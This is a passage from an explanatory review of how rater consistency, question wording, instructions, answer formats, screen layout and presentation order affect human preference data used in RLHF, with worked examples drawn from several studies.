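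Prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater should give them different scores. For example, two people could rate the same ten prompts, five about violence and five harmless, and both would give exactly the same scores next week. Both score the harmless prompts at 5. The stricter rater scores the violent prompts at 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while the other sees a wider range of harm and scores them at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The strict rater has an average of 51 and a ratio of about 0.01, and the other has an average of 32.5 and a ratio of about 0.78. The strict rater looks far more consistent only because their scores for the violent prompts are bunched at the top of the scale.

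This ceiling effect could produce at least part of the link between consistency and strictness. Dividing by each rater's overall variation doesn't remove the effect, because the scores of a strict rater who rates harmless prompts low still vary widely overall. A fairer test would measure consistency by repeating prompts and then compare raters with similar average scores.

The same doubt applies to the finding that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half gave a different label for 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so for 11. If the more consistent half is also stricter, some labels would flip because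 the filter removed lenient raters. Others would flip because a panel of five is small and some prompts score close to 50. They don't report how many labels change when half the raters are removed at random, which would show how much of the 18.6% to attribute to consistency.

The PluriHarms data also contain evidence of stable opinions. The average rater's ratio was clearly below 1, so scores within a theme were more consistent than chance would produce. Li and colleagues found that models tailored to individual raters predicted harm judgments better than models of the consensus, which would be hard to explain if raters differed only through noise. Age, education, income, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

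### The same comparison after three days

Neither dataset tests the central task in RLHF, choosing between two replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, includes a small retest of that task. In the study, 87 people compared replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both replies, but it could use stored facts about the user for only one of them.

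Ten people came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of them, or 68%. When they had originally called one reply "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%). The researchers therefore built their reward model only on the strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had favored one reply.

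The sample is tiny. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. They came from only ten people, so they are not fully independent and the real range is wider. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, although we would expect a gap if close calls are easier to reverse.

The replies were also hard to choose between. Under ordinary instructions for using the stored facts, people preferred the personalized reply in 39% of comparisons and the other in 42%, and rated the rest about the same. In the InstructGPT project, two different people agreed 73% of the time. People should generally agree with themselves at least as often as with others, so the 68% self-agreement rate probably reflects the difficulty of choosing between these replies as much as the consistency of raters in general.

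### What 68% agreement implies

When someone gives two different answers, at least one of them differs from what that person would usually say. Suppose that a rater has a settled view on each comparison and that each answer matches it with probability p. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that a slip on Monday doesn't make a slip on Thursday more likely, and equally likely in both directions. Two answers agree when both match the settled view or both miss it:

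agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An agreement rate of 68% therefore means that each answer matches the rater's settled view 80% of the time. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 85% for the strong preferences and 71% for the slight ones. Agreement is always lower than accuracy here, because a slip on just one occasion makes the two answers differ.

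Random errors at this rate are tolerable, as in the earlier example of flipped votes. If five raters share the same view and each reports it correctly 80% of the time, the majority vote will match that view 94% of the time.

The calculation is valid only if its assumptions hold. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more reliable than they are, while those who have really changed their minds will look less reliable than they are. The scale in this study also had a middle option, "about the same". A rater who moved there from "slightly better" would count as having changed sides, which lowers agreement even though the rater didn't come to prefer the other answer.

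Raters could give the same answer twice 68% of the time if they had a settled view on every comparison and reported it accurately 80% of the time. They could also do so if, as in Converse's mix of fixed views and coin tosses, they had a firm view on 36% of comparisons and guessed on the rest, because their two guesses would match half the time (0.36 + 0.32). Asking twice can't separate these two possibilities, but asking ten times could. Raters would give the same answer all ten times on only about 11% of comparisons in the first case, and on about 36% in the second.

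### Repeated moral choices

In the largest of these retests, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. To keep people from recognizing the repeats, they shuffled the order of the features and which side of the screen each patient appeared on. They followed the design of a smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people took part in up to ten sessions.

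Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, these participants departed from their own most common choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on which two patients they were comparing. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

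These rates aren't directly comparable with the 68% from the chatbot study, because Keswani and colleagues counted how often an answer matched the person's usual choice, which corresponds to p in the formula above. If answers match the usual choice 80% of the time, any two answers agree about 68% of the time, so the hardest kidney comparisons were about as unstable as the chatbot comparisons. For the easiest ones, a 94% match implies agreement of about 89%. Even the 80% figure slightly overstates consistency, because the usual choice is whichever one the person happened to make more often. Someone who made the choice six times by tossing a coin would match their own majority 66% of the time on average.

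Keswani and colleagues asked whether such reversals are noise or a change of mind, and their data suggest that both occur. In three of four tests on the least stable participants, a model fitted to one session's answers predicted later answers less accurately as the questions went on. Pure noise would have kept the error rate high but flat, so some people must have been changing how they decided. Other participants gradually relied more on the one feature they cared about most. The researchers point out that this could be fatigue, in which case a developer should prefer the earlier answers, or people working out what they think, in which case the later answers are better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

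### Could it all be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons to think that inconsistent ratings reflect more than careless reading. The inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and they vary with the wording and type of content. If carelessness, the simpler explanation, were enough, developers would need better quality control and could do without a theory of preference.

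Neither reply settles the matter. An attention check shows that a rater was reading at that moment, but the same rater can skim the next item. Carelessness can also vary with content. Raters have little reason to concentrate on a chatbot's reply to "Hello", and that is where Ghafouri and colleagues found the most non-attitudes.

The kidney study is better evidence for their position. All 404 people had passed every check across several sessions, but they still reversed themselves, more often on comparisons with more tradeoffs. People who took longer to answer were also slightly less stable, whereas haste would have made the faster people less stable. Careless reading probably explains some inconsistent ratings, such as a high score for a reply that only echoes the user, but it doesn't explain well why people who were evidently trying reversed themselves on hard choices.

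### Reliable answers can still be wrong

Some rating tasks produce stable answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two AI answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters later saw some pairs again with the answers in reversed order. They gave the same rating both times in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for similarity in form and 19 of 24 for similarity in meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

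Part of this stability comes from the scale. One step on a five-point scale covers a quarter of its range, so a one-step change, which looks small here, would count as inconsistent on PRISM's slider. The raters were also judging similarity, which may require less weighing of conflicting considerations than deciding which answer is better.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how far different raters agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.61 for form and 0.33 for meaning. Raters repeated their own answers most exactly when judging similarity in meaning, but that was also where they agreed with each other least. Perhaps each rater had a steady idea of what "similar in meaning" meant, but the idea differed from rater to rater.

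Survey researchers distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurement gives the same answer, and validity is how well the answer reflects what the question is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always adds five pounds is reliable but not valid. Likewise, if the woman with the swollen calf still believed the false claim about clots, a retest would record a perfectly stable preference.

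Noise and bias can also occur together. Suppose a rater's usual choice is the longer reply in every comparison, but on careful reading they would prefer it only 60% of the time. If each answer matches the usual choice 80% of the time, a retest will again show 68% agreement, but an answer will match the careful preference only 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Asking the same rater a hundred times and taking the most common answer would raise that only to 60%, because repetition doesn't remove the bias toward longer replies.

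## How do the question's wording and the instructions change the answers?

Rating tasks often ask which reply is more helpful, but raters don't all take the word to mean the same thing. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she lost her job this morning and asks what to do. One reply explains how unemployment benefits work, another consoles her, and a third lists five things to do tomorrow. A rater who thinks "helpful" means informative will choose the first reply, one who thinks it means emotionally supportive the second, and one who thinks it means practical the third. Ghafouri and colleagues give these three readings as an example of different questions that share a label. The raters may not disagree about anything, and if the developer had asked which reply contains the most information, all three might have chosen the first.

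Asking the same raters again would not reveal the problem, because each would repeat the same choice, as with the swollen calf. High agreement between raters doesn't rule it out either. If a trainer tells a whole team that "helpful" means supportive, its members will agree with each other while answering a question the developer never meant to ask.

### Comparing raters who want the same thing

Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different people or groups. In symbols:

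P(answer | trait, group) = P(answer | trait)

The trait is whatever the question should measure, and the vertical bar means "given". If the equation holds, knowing a person's group doesn't help you predict their answer once you know their level of the trait. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when the equation fails for a particular question. For example, a math problem about baseball scores might be unfair to children who have never watched baseball. To find out, a researcher compares children with the same total score on the rest of the test. If those who know baseball still do better on that problem, it measures something besides math.

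The same method could work for ratings. In the invented example below, a developer first measures how much each of 200 raters values comfort, using concrete questions that avoid the word "helpful". The raters then see an informative reply and a consoling one, and answer two questions about them. The percentages are the share of raters who choose the consoling reply.

| How much the rater values comfort | Number of raters (A / B) | "Which would you rather receive?" (A / B) | "Which is more helpful?" (A / B) |
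|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 60 / 10 | 20% / 20% | 40% / 20% |
| Somewhat | 30 / 30 | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% |
| A lot | 10 / 60 | 80% / 80% | 80% / 60% |
| All raters | 100 / 100 | 35% / 65% | 50% / 50% |

*Invented numbers. A and B are two groups of raters.*

On the first question, the groups' totals are far apart, at 35% and 65%. But raters who value comfort equally give the same answers in both groups, so the whole gap comes from Group B having more people who want comfort. On the second question, the totals are identical, but in every row above them Group A chooses the consoling reply 20 points more often, perhaps because its members think that being helpful includes being kind. This difference in how the groups read the question happens to cancel out the difference in their values. A developer who saw only the totals would therefore worry about the first question instead of the second,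 which the groups seem to read differently.

The comparison depends on the score used to match the raters, so it would be unreliable if Group A also understood the questions about comfort differently. The method also requires several questions about the same trait and a record of who answered them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest also asking raters how they interpret the criteria, which would be an easier place to start.

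A developer can train models that adapt to different users when raters value different things, but should fix the question when raters read it differently. Confusing the two cases does harm. A model that adapted to Group A's answers about helpfulness would give its members more comfort than they want. Stricter instructions meant to close the gap on the first question would erase a real difference in taste.

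### A driving game with known goals

It is hard to measure how wording distorts a preference without knowing the original preference. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, addressed this by giving raters a goal. The raters learned a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts one point, or two on brick roads. A coin adds a point, a roadblock subtracts one, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. The raters then saw pairs of short paths, most three moves long, and chose one path from each pair. Because everyone had learned the same point values, the researchers could study how people turn a known goal into a choice.

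People can do this in at least two ways. One is to add up the points so far, a total the researchers call the partial return. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination. Path A goes three squares toward it and scores −3 points. Path B goes three squares away from it but ends on a coin and scores −2 points. A rater who compares partial returns will choose Path B.

Another rater might ask how much each path loses compared with the best possible play. At the start, the vehicle could have finished with 45 points (50 for the destination minus 1 for each of five moves). It still can after Path A, but Path B leaves it eight moves away, so it can finish with at most 40 (−2 − 8 + 50). This loss, called regret, is 0 for Path A and 5 for Path B. This rater will choose Path A, even though both raters want a high score and understand the game equally well.

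A developer who trains on these choices has to assume raters use one rule or the other. The score in the Bradley-Terry formula could be either the points or the regret with its sign reversed. If the developer assumes raters add up points when they are judging the quality of the driving, the algorithm may learn the wrong values for coins and destinations.

### Three ways to change the choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move raters toward each rule. In the first experiment, with about 40 people in each group, they displayed the points or the regret beside each path without telling raters to use it. In the second, they used practice and feedback to train groups of ten raters to calculate one of the quantities and choose by it. In the third, they changed only the question. The table shows how often raters' choices matched the rule the researchers were promoting, compared with a control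 group.

| Change | Rule promoted | Control group | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on the screen | Points | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Quantity on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Points | 54.8% | 65.2% |
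| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the quantities had large effects, but developers couldn't do this in practice, because they would already need the reward function they hope to learn from the ratings to calculate the points or the regret.

Training also worked, but the researchers changed the question for the trained raters too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of wording. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "the highest score so far" or, for regret, the highest possible final score. The trained raters were doing something closer to arithmetic than to stating a preference, and some didn't fully believe in the rule they were applying. When asked how often they had agreed with it, on a scale from 1 to 7, raters trained to count points averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret.

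Raters trained on the points rule still applied it when they moved on to a space game with different point values, but training on regret made no difference in that game. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired the regret-trained raters, who did report more trouble focusing. However, untrained raters already matched the regret rule 73% of the time in the space game, so there was less room for improvement.

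### When a new question changed little

The experiment on wording is the most relevant to ordinary rating tasks, because rewriting a question is easy. Each group of nine raters answered either "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes significantly raised the match with the points rule, by about 10 percentage points. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, and the match with the regret rule fell slightly. The researchers chose these wordings by voting among themselves, whereas survey designers often test questions on respondents first.

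They also tested wording in a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so a sensible decision can turn out badly. This makes it possible to distinguish the regret rule, which judges the decision, from a third rule, which judges the outcome, including luck. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect, with answers matching the regret rule 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% in the control group. The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would move people toward the third rule, but the match with that rule rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which could easily be chance. The question's only significant effect, which the researchers had not intended, was to make answers fit the regret rule better.

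These samples are very small and lost many participants. In the first wording experiment, the researchers discarded data from 33 of the 60 people because they failed comprehension or attention checks. The statistical tests also treated the more than 400 judgments in each group as independent, although they came from only nine people, so the true uncertainty is larger than the tests suggest. The 10-point shift is good evidence that wording can matter, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

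The wording also affected what an algorithm learned from the answers. In the game without tunnels, training on the answers to either new question produced near-optimal driving more often than training on the control group's answers. But an algorithm can learn poorly even from raters who closely follow the rule it assumes. This happened with the raters trained to count points, probably because the set of paths lacked some comparisons that the algorithm needed.

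Most chatbot training uses judgments of single replies, where the two rules differ little, so the researchers expect their method to matter more for longer tasks. The rules could still differ in conversation. When a request is vague, asking the user to clarify it is often a good decision, but the immediate outcome is poor because the user still has no answer. Raters might well judge such a reply differently depending on whether they had to consider the decision or its immediate outcome.

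### Whose view does the question ask for?

Wording can also suggest to raters whose view they should give. Coyne describes three roles for raters and links them to different questions. Raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" are meant to apply the designers' view. Those asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" provide evidence about the public, and those asked "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" provide evidence about a fact. Raters asked whether the system should be able to produce an output at all are closer to making the decision themselves.

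The same person can give different answers to differently worded questions without changing their mind. A rater might find a joke harmless, believe most people would be offended by it, know the company forbids it and think a chatbot should be free to tell it. If asked "Is this joke offensive?", the rater could answer based on any of these views, and the data would not show which one.

### Turning opinions into rules

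Developers can reduce this ambiguity with detailed instructions. Under the guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project to train models that handle images as well as text, raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and must ignore safety, moral responsibility and any effort to discourage harmful behavior. Clear and complete directions for something dangerous can therefore earn a high score, even from a rater who thinks no assistant should give them. That score applies the rule correctly, but it should not be read as the rater's opinion of the reply.

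Telling raters to ignore safety when they score helpfulness is useful if the developer measures safety separately. But the scores can mislead someone who later uses them as evidence of what people find helpful, because people who have never seen the guidelines would probably not call a reply helpful if it got them hurt.

Screening raters has a similar effect. Coyne recounts that OpenAI checked how often candidates for InstructGPT agreed with its researchers, tested how well they flagged sensitive text, and scored the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts. Once the work began, researchers settled borderline cases in a shared chat room. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidates share a developer's view of when a chatbot should refuse a request. If screening removes 6 of them and 36 of the other 40, then 54 of the remaining 58 raters will share that view. Screening alone will have raised the developer's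 support from 60% to 93%.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF, besides being survey research, is content moderation because it determines what a system may produce. They examine OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters. They conclude that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behavior, then filter out or average away any remaining disagreement. The training data therefore reflect a narrow view of what a model should do, even though developers present RLHF as a way to learn people's varied preferences.

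They also find that RLHF falls short of survey standards, for example in defining the population whose views it measures. They think developers publish too little about the process for outsiders to evaluate whether a system reflects a range of views. This argument applies most directly to developers who claim to represent users or the public, which OpenAI did not do for InstructGPT. Coyne calls it "responsibility laundering" when developers keep control of the judgments but present them as the public's.

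### How much is left to the raters?

Anthropic gave less detailed guidance in its 2022 work on RLHF, letting raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely "as they see fit", according to Coyne. The company didn't remove people for disagreeing, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. It hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as worthwhile as a smaller one with more checking.

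In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term "discretion" for this freedom to decide what "better" means, and compare it to the discretion of judges. A judge also has to weigh conflicting principles, but normally explains the decision, and a higher court can overturn it. A rater who clicks on a reply leaves no record of which principle they put first.

To see how raters use this freedom, Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose raters judged helpfulness and safety separately. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which reply, if any, each principle favored. In 15% to 20% of comparisons, at least two principles favored different replies, so raters had to choose between them. In the rest, the principles either agreed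 or had no bearing on the choice.

When the principles agreed on which reply was better, raters still chose the other one in 28.9% of the HH-RLHF comparisons. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so 14.4% of the time for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The researchers selected the principles themselves, so a rater could go against them without breaking any instruction. The principles also counted as agreeing when only one favored a reply and the other 20 had no bearing on the choice. Some of the conflict may also come from GPT-4o's mistakes, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge.

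Their comparison of the three PKU-SafeRLHF questions is more informative about wording. They ranked the principles by how often each one won a conflict. About 26% of pairs of principles switched order between the overall preference and helpfulness rankings, and about 32% between the overall preference and safety rankings. The question therefore affected which principles won, even for the same kind of AI answers. The two percentages are too close, given their margins of error, to show whether raters took "better" to mean "more helpful" or "safer".

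### The case for detailed instructions

Developers can reply that a vague question isn't neutral. If they don't define "helpful", thousands of contractors will each define it themselves, and nobody will know which definitions they used. With a written rule, raters know what the job is, and if the developer publishes the rule, critics have something specific to object to. If a company wants its assistant to follow company policy, it makes sense to hire people who can apply that policy.

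Clear rules should also raise agreement between raters. In the driving game, training raters on regret increased the share of their answers that matched the rule from 68.8% to 75.4%. If raters depart from the rule independently of each other, the formula for repeated answers implies that two of them would agree about 57% of the time before training and 63% after it. This modest gain would reduce the number of comparisons a developer has to buy.

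Agreement among raters is weak evidence that the rule they follow is a good one, though. Raters told to choose the longer reply would agree almost perfectly, but their answers would measure only length. A developer could test how far a rule departs from what people want by giving some of the same comparisons to people who haven't seen the instructions and asking which reply they would rather receive. Where the two sets of answers differ, the developer would at least know that it was choosing its policy over these people's preferences.

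## How do the answer format, the order and the length of the task change the answers?

Even raters who understand a question as the developer meant it can answer differently depending on whether they have to pick an option or put a number on it, like the people described earlier who chose a safe bet but put a higher price on a long shot. To measure how often this happens, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, or a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both of these bets are worth about $3.95 on average. The students picked the bet in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it.

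When students had picked the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time, but when they had picked the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. Random mistakes would have made the two rates closer. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, because they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices.

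Reversals were less common but still lopsided when 14 students played for real money. These students made each choice three times and heard their earlier answers before the last one, but they still reversed 56% of their choices of the safer bet, compared with 11% of their choices of the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the other bet at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that casino patrons in Las Vegas made the same kind of reversal.

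They explain the high prices on riskier bets by proposing that people setting a price start from the prize and adjust downward, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting number. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. The size of the prize affected only the prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only the choices.

Scoring an AI answer is similar to pricing a bet, since in both tasks a person puts a number on one thing at a time. But a bet already contains a dollar amount that can pull the price upward, while a chatbot's reply contains no number on the 1-to-7 rating scale that could pull the score in the same way. If scores and comparisons of replies conflict, they may do so for reasons other than this pull.

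### Scores against comparisons

Developers use both scores and comparisons, and Coyne notes that their technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, if any. In an early test, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score single replies from a small language model on a scale from 1 to 7. People also compared the same replies in pairs and could call them equal. If one reply scored 5 and the other 4, the researchers counted that as a preference for the first. Across 500 pairs, the preferences from scores and comparisons matched only 41% of the time.

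In most of the conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). Scores tied more often than comparisons did (41% against 31%), as one would expect when about 80% of replies shared the three scores above 4. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14% of pairs, which is far below the 60% inconsistency that Bansal and colleagues emphasize but still a third of the pairs in which both formats produced a winner.

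Different people appear to have done the two tasks, so even those reversals don't show that the format changed anyone's mind. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others. They matched 63% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. If you apply the same rule to the scores and the comparisons, they also match 63% of the time. Changing the format may therefore have added little to the existing disagreement between people.

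The reason for the reversals is also unclear. According to the paper's abstract, raters gave denser replies higher scores but favored accuracy when they compared replies. But in one of the paper's worked examples, raters who compared replies chose the denser one, while those who scored replies marked it down.

The format had a clearer effect on which training data looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, all supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared the chosen replies with another model's, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%, against 33.9% for replies taken at random. When people scored the replies instead, the two models' gains over random replies were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5 points. A developer who tested only with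 comparisons would therefore conclude that comparisons make better training data.

### Lawyers, checklists and long memos

Bansal and colleagues showed that the formats conflicted but could not show which one was right. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *JudgmentBench* by setting the order of quality in advance. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a checklist for a securities offering, and 51 practicing lawyers judged the answers. On some tasks, a lawyer scored three answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts that adds points for good features and subtracts them for faults. On the others, the lawyer compared the three answers in pairs, with no ties allowed.

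When raters compared answers, they put the better one first 66.9% of the time. With rubric scoring, the better answer scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring with a rubric took 4.7.

The gap looks much larger when Yang and colleagues pool all the judgments on a task and rank the three levels of quality. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the intended ranking and 0 means no relation, comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. Pooling magnifies small differences in accuracy. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If their judgments are independent, a majority of 17 will be right 93% of the time when each judgment has a 67% chance of being right, but only 64% of the time when that chance is 54%.

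However, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answer and regenerated the weaker one so that it was now the longer of the two, by about the same number of words. 12 of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs again, and the excellent answer's share of the votes fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Suppose that length adds L points to the excellent answer's share when it is longer and takes away the same number when it is shorter, and that everything else about the answer adds Q points. Then:

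50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the excellent answer's lead over 50% was associated with its length. At equal length, it would win about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough, and the share of the lead not associated with length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. The 57% win rate is close to what the rubrics achieved, but the retest left out some kinds of pairs, and the rubrics may also have favored longer answers.

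The lawyers may have been right to choose longer answers. A longer legal memo can cover more exceptions, and the regenerated answers may have improved in substance as they grew. Still, the result weakens the case that comparisons are better at detecting quality, because they may be more sensitive to differences of every kind, including ones the developer doesn't want to reward. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports a similar result for AI judges of speech, which favored speech with richer content 57% to 85% of the time in direct comparisons but gave it no consistent advantage in separate scores.

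Rubrics show where an answer gained or lost points, but in this study they often couldn't separate the answers, since about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Better rubrics might have separated more of the answers, so the experiment is stronger evidence against these 30 checklists than against checklists in general.

### One screen or two

The layout of the screen can also change the answers, even when the question and the options stay the same. The best evidence comes from the tweet-labeling experiment mentioned earlier, described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned each of 917 people in the United States to one of five versions of a labeling task, all with the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets, and three people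 labeled each tweet in each version.

| Version of the task | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

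The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. This fits with satisficing, because a person who has ticked one box on a list can move on without considering the next, but must decide about each label when it has its own screen. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is the most common design, since it takes the fewest clicks.

They then trained language models on the labels from each version and tested them on labels from all five. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on flagged tweets and on unflagged ones. For offensive language, it ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%, and the labels from the single screen produced the worst models, even when the test labels also came from the single screen. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the models trained on the version that asked about offensive language first on each tweet scored lowest,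 so splitting the screen did not always help. The test measures how well a model predicts other people's labels, not whether it is right, because there is no agreed answer to whether many of these tweets are hateful.

These results should apply best to safety ratings, in which people decide whether a single output is violent, insulting or dangerous. They probably apply less well to comparisons between two replies. If a screen layout makes raters score both replies 5 points lower, the same reply still wins. The layout can change the winner only if it affects the two replies differently, for example by drawing attention to tone when one reply is ruder. Kern's experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

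Replacing the raters with AI models doesn't avoid the problem. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same tweets under 12 task designs. When a model repeated the task under the same design, it almost always gave the same labels, with a typical agreement of 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the design changed, agreement fell to 0.76. The share of tweets that the models flagged had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points across designs, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points for people across Kern's five versions. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the models' designs included changes that the human raters never faced, such as labeling six tweets at once.

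### First or second, read or heard

The order in which raters see or hear two replies can affect their scores. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested this with 100 pairs of replies from PRISM. The 94 participants saw or heard the replies one after the other, in varying order. They scored each reply on a hidden scale from 1 to 100, then named a winner or a tie. The second reply scored 2.6 points higher on average, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 4.7. A likely reason is that people remember the latest reply better.

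An effect of this size matters only for close calls, because when people who read the replies named a winner, their scores for the two replies typically differed by 34 points. The favored position may also depend on the task, since Broukhim and colleagues cite other work in which the first reply had the advantage. Developers can easily make the error random instead of systematic by randomizing the order, so that each reply gets the better position half the time. Bansal and colleagues went further with their AI judge by asking it about each pair in both orders and recording a tie whenever its choice changed.

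Broukhim and colleagues mainly wanted to compare reading with listening. Half of the participants read the replies, and half heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. The researchers averaged about nine scores per reply in each group, then checked which reply in each pair had the higher average. Readers and listeners favored the same reply in only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what would be expected by chance.

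Some of this disagreement is noise that would also occur between two groups of readers. The reliability of one reader's score was 0.24, where 1 is perfect, and that of nine readers' average was 0.74. Agreement between the groups also rose for pairs with a clearer winner. But the medium also made a difference, with some replies working better aloud and others in writing. A statistical model that let the medium's effect vary from prompt to prompt fit the data significantly better than one that didn't, even though there was no overall shift toward one reply or the other.

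Listeners can't skim or jump back to a list, and they had to hear each reply in full before judging it. They were also somewhat less influenced by length than readers. PRISM's replies were written to be read, so the study doesn't show how people would judge replies composed for speech. But it gives developers a reason not to assume that preferences from text comparisons will carry over when they train a voice assistant.

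### Ties and "don't know"

Many rating tasks, including NVIDIA's, don't let raters call two replies equal. Forcing a choice may pick up slight preferences that raters would otherwise not bother to report, but a rater who sees no difference has to invent one.

Raters seem to use ties sensibly when they are available. In the study of reading and listening, people who declared a tie had scored the two replies only 3 or 4 points apart on average. The line between a tie and a win varies, though. Readers who named a winner had scored the replies 42 points apart on average, and listeners only 28, so a developer can't assume that "better" means the same strength of preference in both media.

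Suppose that out of 100 raters, 60 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 30 see no difference. If raters must choose and the 30 choose at random, A wins by 75 to 25, which is a lead of 1.10 in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the developer allows ties and then discards them, as Bansal and colleagues did when training their reward model, A wins by 60 to 10, a lead of 1.79. Discarding ties therefore makes the difference look larger than forcing a choice does, though A wins either way. But if the undecided raters all chose the longer reply, the error would be systematic and could reverse a close contest.

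A forced choice can produce a winner even when the judge scores both answers almost equally, as AI judges illustrate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o-mini scored two sets of answers separately, the scores differed by only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale, and the overall difference was not significant. The model still picked winners when it had to compare the answers, but on many questions where the scores were nearly equal, its pick changed when the researchers asked again.

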